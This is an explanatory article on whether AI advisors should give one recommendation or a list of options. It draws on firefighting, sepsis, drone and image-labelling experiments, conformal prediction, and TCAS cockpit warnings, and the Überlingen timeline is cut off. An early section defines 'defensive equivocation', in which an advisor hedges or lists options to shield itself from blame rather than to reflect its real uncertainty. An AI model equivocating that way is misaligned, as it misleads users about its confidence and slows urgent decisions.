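# When an AI advisor should commit to one recommendation instead of listing options

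## What committing and listing options mean

An AI advisor is a computer system that advises people on what to do, such as a chatbot answering a parent's question about a fever, a decision aid at a hospital bedside or a warning device in a cockpit. It commits when it recommends a single action, and lists options when it sets out several and leaves the choice to the person. It can also decline to answer. Engineers and physicians have worked on problems like this since the 1970s. The form of the answer matters most in emergencies, because working through a list takes time and skill, and a person may follow a single recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

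Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe a firefighter who led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and directed water at it. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off, tried again, and noticed that the house was growing intensely hot and very quiet. Suppose he could have asked an AI advisor over a headset what to do next. It might have answered in any of four ways:

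- a single instruction: "Get everyone out now. The fire may be below you."
- a ranked list: "Most likely you haven't reached the seat of the fire, so move further in. Less likely, it is below you, so get out. Least likely, the room needs venting."
- an unranked list with disclaimers: "Several things might explain this. You could move in, vent the room, call for a second hose or withdraw. Every fire is different, and only the officer on the scene can judge."
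- a refusal: "I can't advise on live emergencies."

The real firefighter had no advisor. He ordered the crew out without knowing why. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew leaving.

The single instruction is a *commitment*. It names one action to take now, states any doubt briefly and does not ask the person to choose. An advisor can commit without being certain, as in the instruction above, which includes the word "may". Both lists are *option lists*, which give the person two or more possible actions or diagnoses to choose from. The refusal is an *abstention*.

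A *hedge* is wording that weakens a claim, such as "might" or "it could also be". It is informative only if it appears more often when the claim is wrong. If an advisor attaches "might" to every sentence, the word doesn't help the listener tell which claims are less reliable. *Defensive equivocation* is hedging or listing that protects the advisor from blame and does not track its real uncertainty. The disclaimer about the officer on the scene looks like an example, but establishing that would require comparing many answers, not just one, with what turned out to be true.

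Researchers also use that comparison to measure *calibration*, the agreement between an advisor's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated advisor makes with 70% confidence are true. *Calibrated commitment* means committing when confidence and the consequences of error and delay justify it, and listing options or abstaining otherwise. *Over-reliance* means following an advisor's wrong output when the person could have done better alone. Developers influence all of these habits when they grade a model's answers and when they set the penalty for wrong answers in training. They often grade with a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria, usually weighted, that a human or another model applies.

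### What a list costs

A person who receives a list has to read the options, compare them and choose one. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes the textbook version of this work. The decision maker generates options and criteria, weights the criteria, rates each option and calculates which is best. An advisor that supplies a list generates the options but leaves the other steps to the reader. Three options judged on speed, danger and chance of success require nine ratings, and a fourth option adds three more. Few people in a burning house would do this formally, but even a rough comparison takes attention away from the fire.

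Extra text slows people down. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took 4.0 times as long with a written explanation of the suggestion as with no explanation, and 1.9 times as long with only the important features highlighted. It took 54% as long when the suggestion matched the participant's first choice as when it differed. These multiples do not apply directly to lists of options, because participants were reading explanations. Disagreement probably slows people reading lists too, since a list of rival actions always includes something that conflicts with the person's first idea.

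Conflicting options can be unwelcome even to specialists. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical-care physicians received AI advice on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw one recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Six physicians, five of them in the group with options to consider, wrote that diverging suggestions confused them or made them uncomfortable. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Six is a small number among the 158 who left comments, but the physicians spent a median of only 106 seconds per case and had no patient in front of them.

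Ambulance crews work in worse conditions. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, who described having too much to take in at scenes and a "tunnel vision" that made them miss things. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their mental load or break their concentration. Four thought it could take too long to use, especially if they had to check its output against another source. Most of the clinicians had never used such a tool on a call, so these are expectations. But they were speaking from experience when they said that under stress they fall back on their training and follow the protocol.

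### How experienced people decide under pressure

Klein and colleagues had found something similar among fire commanders. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done more than one thing. The officers made 132 of these decisions in under a minute, many in under thirty seconds. In 127 of the 156, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. In 18, fewer than 12%, he consciously compared options. In the other 11, he faced something unfamiliar and had to devise a course of action.

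The researchers called this *recognition-primed decision making*. The commander reads cues such as the colour of the smoke or the sound of the building, matches them to a prototype built up over hundreds of fires, and takes the action associated with it. If he has doubts, he imagines carrying out the action to see whether it would work. The firefighter in the burning house credited his escape to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that he left because the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect did not match the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

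In "option selection", one of the study's categories, a commander would receive options from somewhere else and choose among them, much as someone does when an advisor offers a list. None of the decisions studied fell into this category. This shows that the commanders did not normally work by picking from somebody else's list. It does not show that a list would have harmed them, since nobody was routinely offering them one.

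The method has weaknesses. The officers were recalling events, sometimes from years before, and the interviewers often had to infer what the alternatives had been. Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They also studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided well, and they did find errors of judgment. However, the interviewers probed first for deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when the officers did not report one, which should have worked against the result.

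Recognition also has limits. When a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was beyond anything the local crews had seen, the firefighters compared or constructed options at 12 of 22 decision points, mostly while consulting as a group. People deliberate when they have time and no prototype. A member of the public in an emergency usually has neither time nor a prototype, so a single recommendation, if it is right, can replace the recognition an expert would have had.

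### The automation scale

Engineers have a standard scale for these forms of advice. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people and computers might share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and gave rise to a ten-level scale of automation. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made standard in 2000, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upwards it also carries out the action, at first only with the person's approval, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

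Option lists are at levels 2 and 3, and commitment is at level 4. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) cites the cockpit warning "pull up!" as an example of level 4, because the system suggests a single action and leaves the pilot to perform it. A system that commits is therefore still far from autonomous, because the person can refuse. Designers of other tools often stop one level lower. In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software for exploring data with an automated agent, 20 of 36 systems offered a few options, which an analyst at a desk has time to compare.

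### A rule for choosing between them

A small calculation combines the advisor's knowledge, the person's skill and the value lost to delay. Let *p* be the chance that the advisor's top recommendation is right, *P* the chance that its list contains the right action, and *q* the chance that the person picks that action if it is listed. Let *V* be how much more a right choice is worth than a wrong one, and *D* the value lost to the extra delay that the list causes.

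If the advisor commits and the person follows, the expected value is *pV*. If the advisor lists, the right action has to be on the list and the person has to choose it, which happens with probability *Pq*, and the delay has to come off the total. The expected value is *PqV* − *D*. Commitment is better when *pV* > *PqV* − *D*, and dividing by *V* gives the rule:

**Commit when *p* > *Pq* − *D*/*V*.**

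The ratio *D*/*V* is the share of a right choice's value that is lost to delay. If each minute of delay reduces that value by 6% of the original amount, *D*/*V* is 0.06 for a list that takes one extra minute and 0.18 for one that takes three.

In this example, an advisor's top recommendation is right 70% of the time, and its list contains the right action 95% of the time. A novice picks correctly from the list with probability 0.70, and an expert with probability 0.90. The value of committing is 0.70 in every row below.

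| Cost of delay, *D*/*V* | List, novice | List, expert | Better for the novice | Better for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.855 | commit | list |
| 0.06 | 0.605 | 0.795 | commit | list |
| 0.18 | 0.485 | 0.675 | commit | commit |

The novice does worse with the list even when delay causes no loss, because 0.95 × 0.70 is only 0.665. The expert does better with the list as long as the loss from delay is less than 15.5% of the stake. The more urgent the decision, the more skill a person needs to benefit from a list. For the list to match a single recommendation, *q* must be about 0.74 with no loss from delay, 0.80 when *D*/*V* is 0.06 and 0.93 when it is 0.18.

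Someone who always takes the top item on a ranked list is right 70% of the time, the same as under commitment, and loses only the time spent reading. The novice in the table does slightly worse because he sometimes rejects the top item when it is right. An unranked list has no top item to fall back on. Someone who picks at random from three options has a *q* of one third, which makes the list worth less than 0.32.

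A longer list raises *P* but tends to lower *q*. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this trade-off formally. In its system, an expert must choose a label for each case from a set of possible labels. A statistical method called conformal prediction controls *P*, how often the set includes the true label. The paper estimates *q* by dividing the expert's unaided chance of naming the right label by the combined unaided chances of all the labels in the set. Suppose a doctor working alone would name the right diagnosis 60% of the time, mistake it for a second disease 20% of the time and for a third 10% of the time. If the list contains only the right diagnosis and the second disease, *q* is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Adding the third disease lowers *q* to 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. The best list length maximizes the product *Pq*, and sometimes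 that length is one.

One of the rule's strong assumptions is that a list without the right action always leads to failure, although a person might think of the answer anyway. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets (2023)* gives this assumption some support. People labelling images did worse overall when they were free to answer outside the list than when they had to choose from it. With that freedom, they chose a wrong label when the right one was listed more often than they found the right label when it was missing.

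The rule also assumes that the person always follows a single recommendation, but physicians in the sepsis experiment often did not. Always following the recommended treatment would have produced the best available choice in 31.8% of decisions, while the physicians who saw it made the best choice in 56.3%. When the advice was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring plan, with a little more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, which was usually better for the patient than a plan further away. They still showed some over-reliance, choosing the exact treatment the AI named more often than unaided physicians did, with no significant difference between good and bad advice. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider made the best choice in 47.9% of decisions, but Sivaraman and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the gap between this and 56.3%. None of the formats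 differed significantly from no advice at all, at 47.1%.

A fuller version of the rule would replace *p* with the chance that the person takes the right action after hearing the recommendation. This can happen because the advice is right and the person follows it, or because the advice is wrong and the person finds the right action anyway. If people accept 90% of right recommendations and recover from 30% of wrong ones, an advisor with a *p* of 0.70 produces right actions 72% of the time (0.63 + 0.09). Urgency probably pushes behaviour back towards the simple rule. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were generally reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, but relied on the AI significantly more under time pressure.

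Poor calibration affects the decision by distorting *p*. If the advisor believes its top recommendation is right 70% of the time and the true figure is 60%, it will give the novice a single recommendation when the list, at 0.665, would have served him better, provided the delay did little harm.

### The action threshold

The rule's other major assumption is that all wrong actions are equally bad. This was false in the burning house, where leaving unnecessarily would have lost the crew some minutes of firefighting, while staying when they should have left could have killed them.

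Medicine has a standard tool for unequal errors. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer. The *benefit* is how much better off a patient who has the disease will be with treatment than without it. The *harm* is how much worse off a patient who does not have the disease will be with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is *r*, treatment brings an expected gain of *r* × benefit and an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × harm. The two are equal at the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting:

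**action threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)**

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked groups of postgraduate health students to estimate such thresholds by dividing 100 points among the harms of acting wrongly and of failing to act. One group of 12 considered whether to switch a patient with HIV to second-line drugs in a poor setting where doctors could not test whether the first drugs were still working. They gave 24.3 points to the harms of switching unnecessarily and 75.7 to those of failing to switch, including the lost benefit of the new drugs. A doctor who accepted those weights would therefore switch if the chance that the first drugs had failed was above a threshold of 24.3%, even if they were probably still working. A second group, given the same question, arrived at a threshold of 45.6%.

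An advisor can therefore be right to commit to an action even when the diagnosis behind it is unlikely. The firefighter's list put "move further in" first and getting out, the safest action, second because it ranked actions by how probable their explanations seemed. But staying could cause deaths if the building was dangerous, while leaving unnecessarily would lose only minutes, so even a very small chance of danger was enough to justify getting out.

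*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the test is worth its risks. An AI advisor's closest equivalent to a test is asking the person a question, which also takes time.

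The formula works only if the probability and the values are independent of each other. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that they are not independent when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the event then counts twice. They also add a term for the patient's preferences. In their version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally. An advisor that knows the medical probabilities but not the patient's preferences can still set the wrong threshold.

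## Experiments that vary the number of options

The rule for choosing between committing and listing depends on *q*, the chance that a person picks the right action from a list that contains it. Researchers can estimate *q* by giving people the same problem with lists of different lengths and counting how often they choose correctly.

### The drone experiment

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with a deadline. Online, 274 members of the public oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying itself. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind, a failed propeller or an obstacle ahead, and the display highlighted the relevant sensor readings. Then the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at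 a particular place. The participant had seven seconds to choose, and afterwards learned whether the drone had survived.

A simulated AI controlled how many of the six actions a participant could select. One group could select all six. For the other three groups, the interface greyed out all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine rounds, only one action would save the drone, and every group could select it. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted all participants to experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility. They excluded that round from the accuracy scores.

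People with one selectable action were right more often than people in any other group, and they decided faster. In the paper's statistical model, their decision time by the ninth round was 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.5 or 3.6 seconds for the other groups. They also found the task less demanding than the groups with four or six actions did, but the difference from the group with two was not significant.

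In the overall comparison, the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), which later discussed the same experiment, called it surprising that only the restriction to a single action improved performance. The way the researchers selected the wrong actions may explain part of this. They filled the shorter lists with the mistakes people had made most often in an earlier study. Cutting the list from six to two therefore removed actions that few people would have picked and left the most tempting mistake in place. An AI that shortens a list by dropping the least plausible items would often do the same.

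A more detailed analysis, which leaves out the one-action group and follows the others over time, suggests that long lists did hurt beginners. At the start, people with six actions were about 16 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but by the ninth round the gap had almost closed. The same estimates imply that people with two actions were right only about half the time at the start, no better than chance, and between 60% and 70% of the time later on. Running out of time counted as a mistake. For these novices, *q* was far below 1 even with a list of two that always contained the right action.

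The experiment's main limit is that the one-action group was always offered the right action, so its members could fail only by running out of time or rejecting it. The result shows how much a perfect advisor can help, but not how accurate an advisor must be before it should commit to one recommendation. If the single action had been right 60% of the time, that group could have scored no more than 60%, slightly less than people with two actions achieved after some practice. But an AI that was wrong that often would also omit the right action from some of its lists, which never happened in this experiment. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that near-perfect recommendations are unusual in practice and that overseers will tend to follow wrong ones too.

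The experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) could not show whether people would catch a bad recommendation. Doing nothing never saved a drone, so participants had little reason to refuse. They deliberately rejected every action in 22 of about 700 decisions in the one-action group and in 6 to 11 in each of the other groups.

### Autonomy and responsibility

Despite its accuracy, the group with one selectable action reported less autonomy than the others. Its members agreed less with statements such as "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." They also found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. The groups did not differ in how much fun they had, which was the study's measure of motivation.

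Participants answered these questions after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. The table shows how many points higher, on a seven-point scale, each group with a choice rated its autonomy and the meaningfulness of its work than the one-action group did. These differences are the model's estimates.

| Compared with one action | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, two actions | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
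| Autonomy, four actions | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Autonomy, six actions | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Meaningfulness, two actions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Meaningfulness, four actions | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Meaningfulness, six actions | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The autonomy gaps were small and not significant after the first round, and two to three times as large by the fifth. Faas and colleagues conclude that the effect grew over time, but most of that growth came early, and the gap for the two-action group later shrank. The gaps in meaningfulness widened more steadily. Participants interacted with the system for only about ten minutes, so the experiment can't show how months of such work would affect motivation.

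Two actions were enough to preserve most of the feeling of autonomy. The researchers suggest that designers could therefore remove bad options without making people feel powerless. They also warn that designers might offer *pseudo-choices*, which make people feel in control but have little practical effect. An advisor that pads its one serious recommendation with implausible alternatives would be offering pseudo-choices.

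Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because participants found out after every round whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control.

Responsibility followed a similar pattern. After the unavoidable crash in the last round, people with one selectable action felt less morally responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. People without a choice also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible.

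These findings concern restriction, which is stronger than commitment because it removes the other actions. The experiment had no group that saw one action highlighted and could still select the other five, which would have been the closest test of commitment. People in such a group would probably have felt more autonomous than those with a single selectable action, and they would have had more chances to make mistakes.

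### Lists that grow with uncertainty

Each group in the drone experiment had a list of fixed length. A *prediction set* is a list whose length varies from case to case. A system that uses prediction sets commits to one answer when the model's confidence is fairly high and lists several when it is not. This resembles calibrated commitment, but it does not account for how much harm an error or delay would do.

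*Conformal prediction* is a common way to build these sets, and it works with any model that scores each possible answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version. In an invented example of this version, a model assigns probabilities to four causes of breathlessness, and a hospital wants lists that contain the true cause 90% of the time.

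1. The hospital collects cases that the model did not see in training and for which doctors know the true cause. This is the *calibration set*. Here it contains 19 patients.
2. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause. If the model gave the true cause a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
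3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds a cutoff. With *n* patients and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1) × 0.90, rounded up if necessary. Here that is 20 × 0.90, or position 18. If the four highest scores are 0.60, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.94, the cutoff is 0.80.
4. For each new patient, it lists every cause whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, this means every cause with a probability of at least 0.20.

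Suppose the model gives patient A probabilities of 0.91 for pneumonia, 0.05 for heart failure, 0.03 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.01 for asthma. Patient B's probabilities are more evenly spread, with 0.45 for heart failure, 0.30 for pneumonia, 0.15 for a clot and 0.10 for asthma. The hospital can choose a different target, which moves the cutoff.

| Target | Lowest probability listed | Patient A | Patient B |
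|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | pneumonia | heart failure |
| 90% | 0.20 | pneumonia | heart failure, pneumonia |
| 95% | 0.06 | pneumonia | all four causes |

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes giving longer lists at higher targets as hedging. This hedging can be informative because patient B gets a longer list than patient A at the same target.

The method assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 19 earlier ones. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model needs longer lists to reach the target.

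### What the guarantee promises

*Coverage* is the proportion of lists that contain the right answer, written *P* in the commit-or-list rule. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over many cases, so a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that patient B's list has a 90% chance of containing the true cause. A hospital could reach 95% coverage overall with 99% in the easiest five-sixths of its cases and only 75% in the rest. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as applying to each individual case. The mistake matters most in hard cases, where coverage may be well below the average.

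The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The exact condition, called *exchangeability*, is that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. A new disease or a different mix of patients can break it. Nineteen patients are enough for an example, but a hospital that calibrated on so few could end up with coverage noticeably above or below its target. The typical deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

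High coverage can be worthless, since a list of every possible answer always contains the right one. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) studies models that sort patients into three diagnostic categories related to Parkinson's disease. To account for this problem, it reports the average length of the lists and how often they included all three categories, as well as the coverage.

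A plain prediction set doesn't show which of its items is most credible or account for how harmful each mistake would be. In the example, the 90% list for patient B leaves out the blood clot, which has a probability of 0.15 and could kill the patient if doctors missed it. Under the action threshold, doctors might still need to test for the clot or treat it.

### Sets compared with fixed lists and single answers

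Coverage is a property of the list, but measuring *q* requires experiments with people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether varying the length of a list helps on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a list of three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list had nearly the same coverage, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Participants could choose an answer not on the list.

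People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did not test this difference for significance. The lower figure was close to the 55.4% that people achieved when they were always given three answers.

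The study had no group that saw only the model's top answer. Such a group might well have done better on the emotion task, where the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. On that task and the task about names, the model alone was more accurate than the participants who saw sets of options, but it was less accurate at recognising objects. Listing options on the emotion task would have reduced accuracy unless the people advised were much better judges than these participants.

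*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a group that saw a single answer. The researchers divided 600 people into four equal groups and asked them to label photographs from a catalogue of 1,000 labels. One group had no AI help. The other three saw either the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set, and could search the catalogue for a different label. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. These averages depend heavily on the choice of images, three-quarters of which the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur, frost and snow.

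On the easier corrupted images, where the AI was right, accuracy fell from 89.6% with one answer to 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a conformal set. Every display contained the right label, so coverage could not explain the difference. The conformal sets averaged 5 labels for half of these images and 28 for the other half. They also lacked the confidence figures shown in the other displays, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy with these sets.

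Short lists did better than a single answer when the model's top answer was doubtful. On the harder uncorrupted images with shorter sets, averaging 8 labels, the top answer was right only 40% of the time. People shown just that answer were right 55.6% of the time, because they rejected some of the model's mistakes. Accuracy was 64.5% for people shown ten answers and 74.2% for people shown a set, although the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring groups overlapped. Where the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy for people shown a set fell to 52.8%.

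The hardest corrupted images show what happens when the AI is usually wrong.

| Hard corrupted images | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (about 30 labels): display contained the right label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Shorter sets: people were right | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (about 91 labels): display contained the right label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
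| Longer sets: people were right | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the images with shorter sets, people who saw a single wrong answer did somewhat worse than people with no help, which suggests over-reliance. Lists helped because they often contained the right label. For the images with longer sets, people did no better with any display than they did alone. The ten-answer list hurt performance most, because all ten answers were usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system should perhaps withhold its predictions in such cases.

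Lists may discourage people from searching further. About 60% of the single-answer group said they had used the catalogue to find a better match, compared with about a quarter of each group that saw a list. People may look elsewhere when a single answer seems wrong, whereas they may assume that a list includes the right one.

Varying the length of lists can also affect some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with people that prediction sets could lead to unequal outcomes between groups that anti-discrimination rules protect. Giving every group the same coverage made the inequality worse, probably because the groups that are hardest for the model to predict then get the longest lists. Giving the groups lists of similar length reduced the inequality.

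### Forcing people to choose from the list

In the studies by Cresswell and Zhang, people could ignore the list. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez also tested a system that required people to choose from the list, and found that people did better with this requirement. Their image-labelling study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 participants, who made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images in 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the model 84.8%. For each image, the researchers tested every list that their method could produce, showing different lists to different people. Unless the images were very easy, people were more likely to find the right label in a short list than in a long one. This supports the assumption that *q* falls as lists grow.

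Under forced choice, even someone who knows the right answer must get the case wrong when the list omits it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use the term *counterfactual harm* for cases where the system causes a person to fail who would have been right alone. Their method keeps the frequency of this harm below a limit the designer chooses. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a designer who wants fewer of these failures may have to accept more mistakes overall. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses some of the same image-labelling data to study when a system should show people its list and when it should withhold it.

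The results above concern labels, but *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to actions, in a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 forest tiles. On each turn the player chooses one burning tile to put out, and then the fire spreads at random to neighbouring tiles. An AI that had learned the game scored every burning tile, and players could choose only among tiles whose scores were close enough to the best one. They had one option when a single tile stood out and more when several scored about the same. Conformal prediction also gives longer lists when no option is clearly best, but this system did not use it and gave no coverage guarantee.

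The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games with different settings for how close a tile's score had to be to the top score for players to be allowed to choose it. The best setting allowed only tiles that scored within about 0.1 of the top tile on a scale from 0 to 1. Players with this setting did about 30% better than players who could choose any burning tile, as measured by how many tiles caught fire. They also did 2.3% better than the AI playing alone, which is equivalent to a person following a single recommendation on every turn. That difference was statistically significant, but most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI's knowledge rather than the players' choices. The researchers call it a toy game and caution that the result may not carry over to real tasks.

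### Time pressure

The sets did not consistently save time. Cresswell and colleagues found that people with conformal sets were the fastest group on two tasks, but the difference was significant only on the task about names. On the emotion task, people without help were fastest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people took about 20 minutes on average to complete the 16 images, and those with ten answers or a set took slightly longer than those with one answer or no help.

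Neither experiment put people under real time pressure. Cresswell and colleagues showed the photographs of objects for only 0.22 seconds, which made them hard to recognise, but participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. In the wildfire game, the fire did not spread until the player had moved. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had a ten-second countdown on half of their slides, but the AI gave them a single estimate of the share of tumour cells rather than a list. The drone experiment had both lists and a deadline, but its lists had fixed lengths and always contained the right action.

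None of these experiments compared a prediction set with a single fallible answer under time pressure. Most of them also tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a 2025 trial tested family doctors, comparing alerts that offered one alternative with alerts that offered several. If the commit-or-list rule is right, a deadline would favour the single answer, especially for novices, but it would take an experiment to show how accurate that answer has to be.

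## Cockpit warnings and route advice

Pilots face both a real deadline and advice that may be wrong, a combination those experiments lacked. They have about half a minute to avoid a collision, often not much longer to deal with ice on the aircraft, and usually several minutes to choose another airport.

### One instruction in half a minute

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a warning device on airliners. It works independently of air traffic controllers and acts as a last resort when they have failed to keep two aircraft apart. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how it works:

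1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The delay before the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the altitude.
2. Every second, the computer estimates how long the two aircraft will take to reach their closest point. In the simplest case, this is the distance between them divided by the speed at which it is shrinking.
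3. If the aircraft are on course to pass too close, TCAS gives a *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic") when 48 seconds remain. This tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. When 35 seconds remain, it gives a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction. These are the thresholds above 20,000 feet.
4. To choose a direction, the computer projects a climb and a descent and compares the vertical distance each would create. It avoids sending an aircraft through the other's altitude if it can.
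5. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange their choices over a data link, so that one pilot hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".
6. The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

The calculation uses time because a fast jet arrives sooner than a light aircraft from the same distance. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, credits the American scientist John Morrel with proposing this idea in 1956.

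If each computer gave its pilot a list instead, the two pilots could easily make incompatible choices. Either could safely climb, but only if the other did not. Suppose each pilot independently climbs with probability *a* and otherwise descends. The chance that they go the same way is *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is 50% if each is equally likely to climb or descend and 68% if both climb 80% of the time, so shared habits make the problem worse. Skill alone cannot raise *q*, a pilot's chance of picking the right action from the list, because the right action depends on what the other pilot does.

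Ranked lists would help if the two aircraft's computers put opposite actions at the top. But if each pilot independently chose the top action 90% of the time, exactly one pilot would choose something else in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A single instruction has the same weakness if pilots feel free to ignore it.

Many encounters need only one aircraft to move. EUROCONTROL reports that in encounters where at least one aircraft had TCAS, only one aircraft received an instruction in 80% of cases and both did in 16%. TCAS gives no warning about an aircraft whose transponder is off, as happened over Brazil in 2006, when two aircraft collided and 154 people died.

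### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed almost at a right angle. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar. He was also using a second screen to guide a delayed Airbus to another airport, and he noticed the danger late.

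| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev pilot was just starting to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot said that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
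| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, then gave the wrong position for the Boeing. |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
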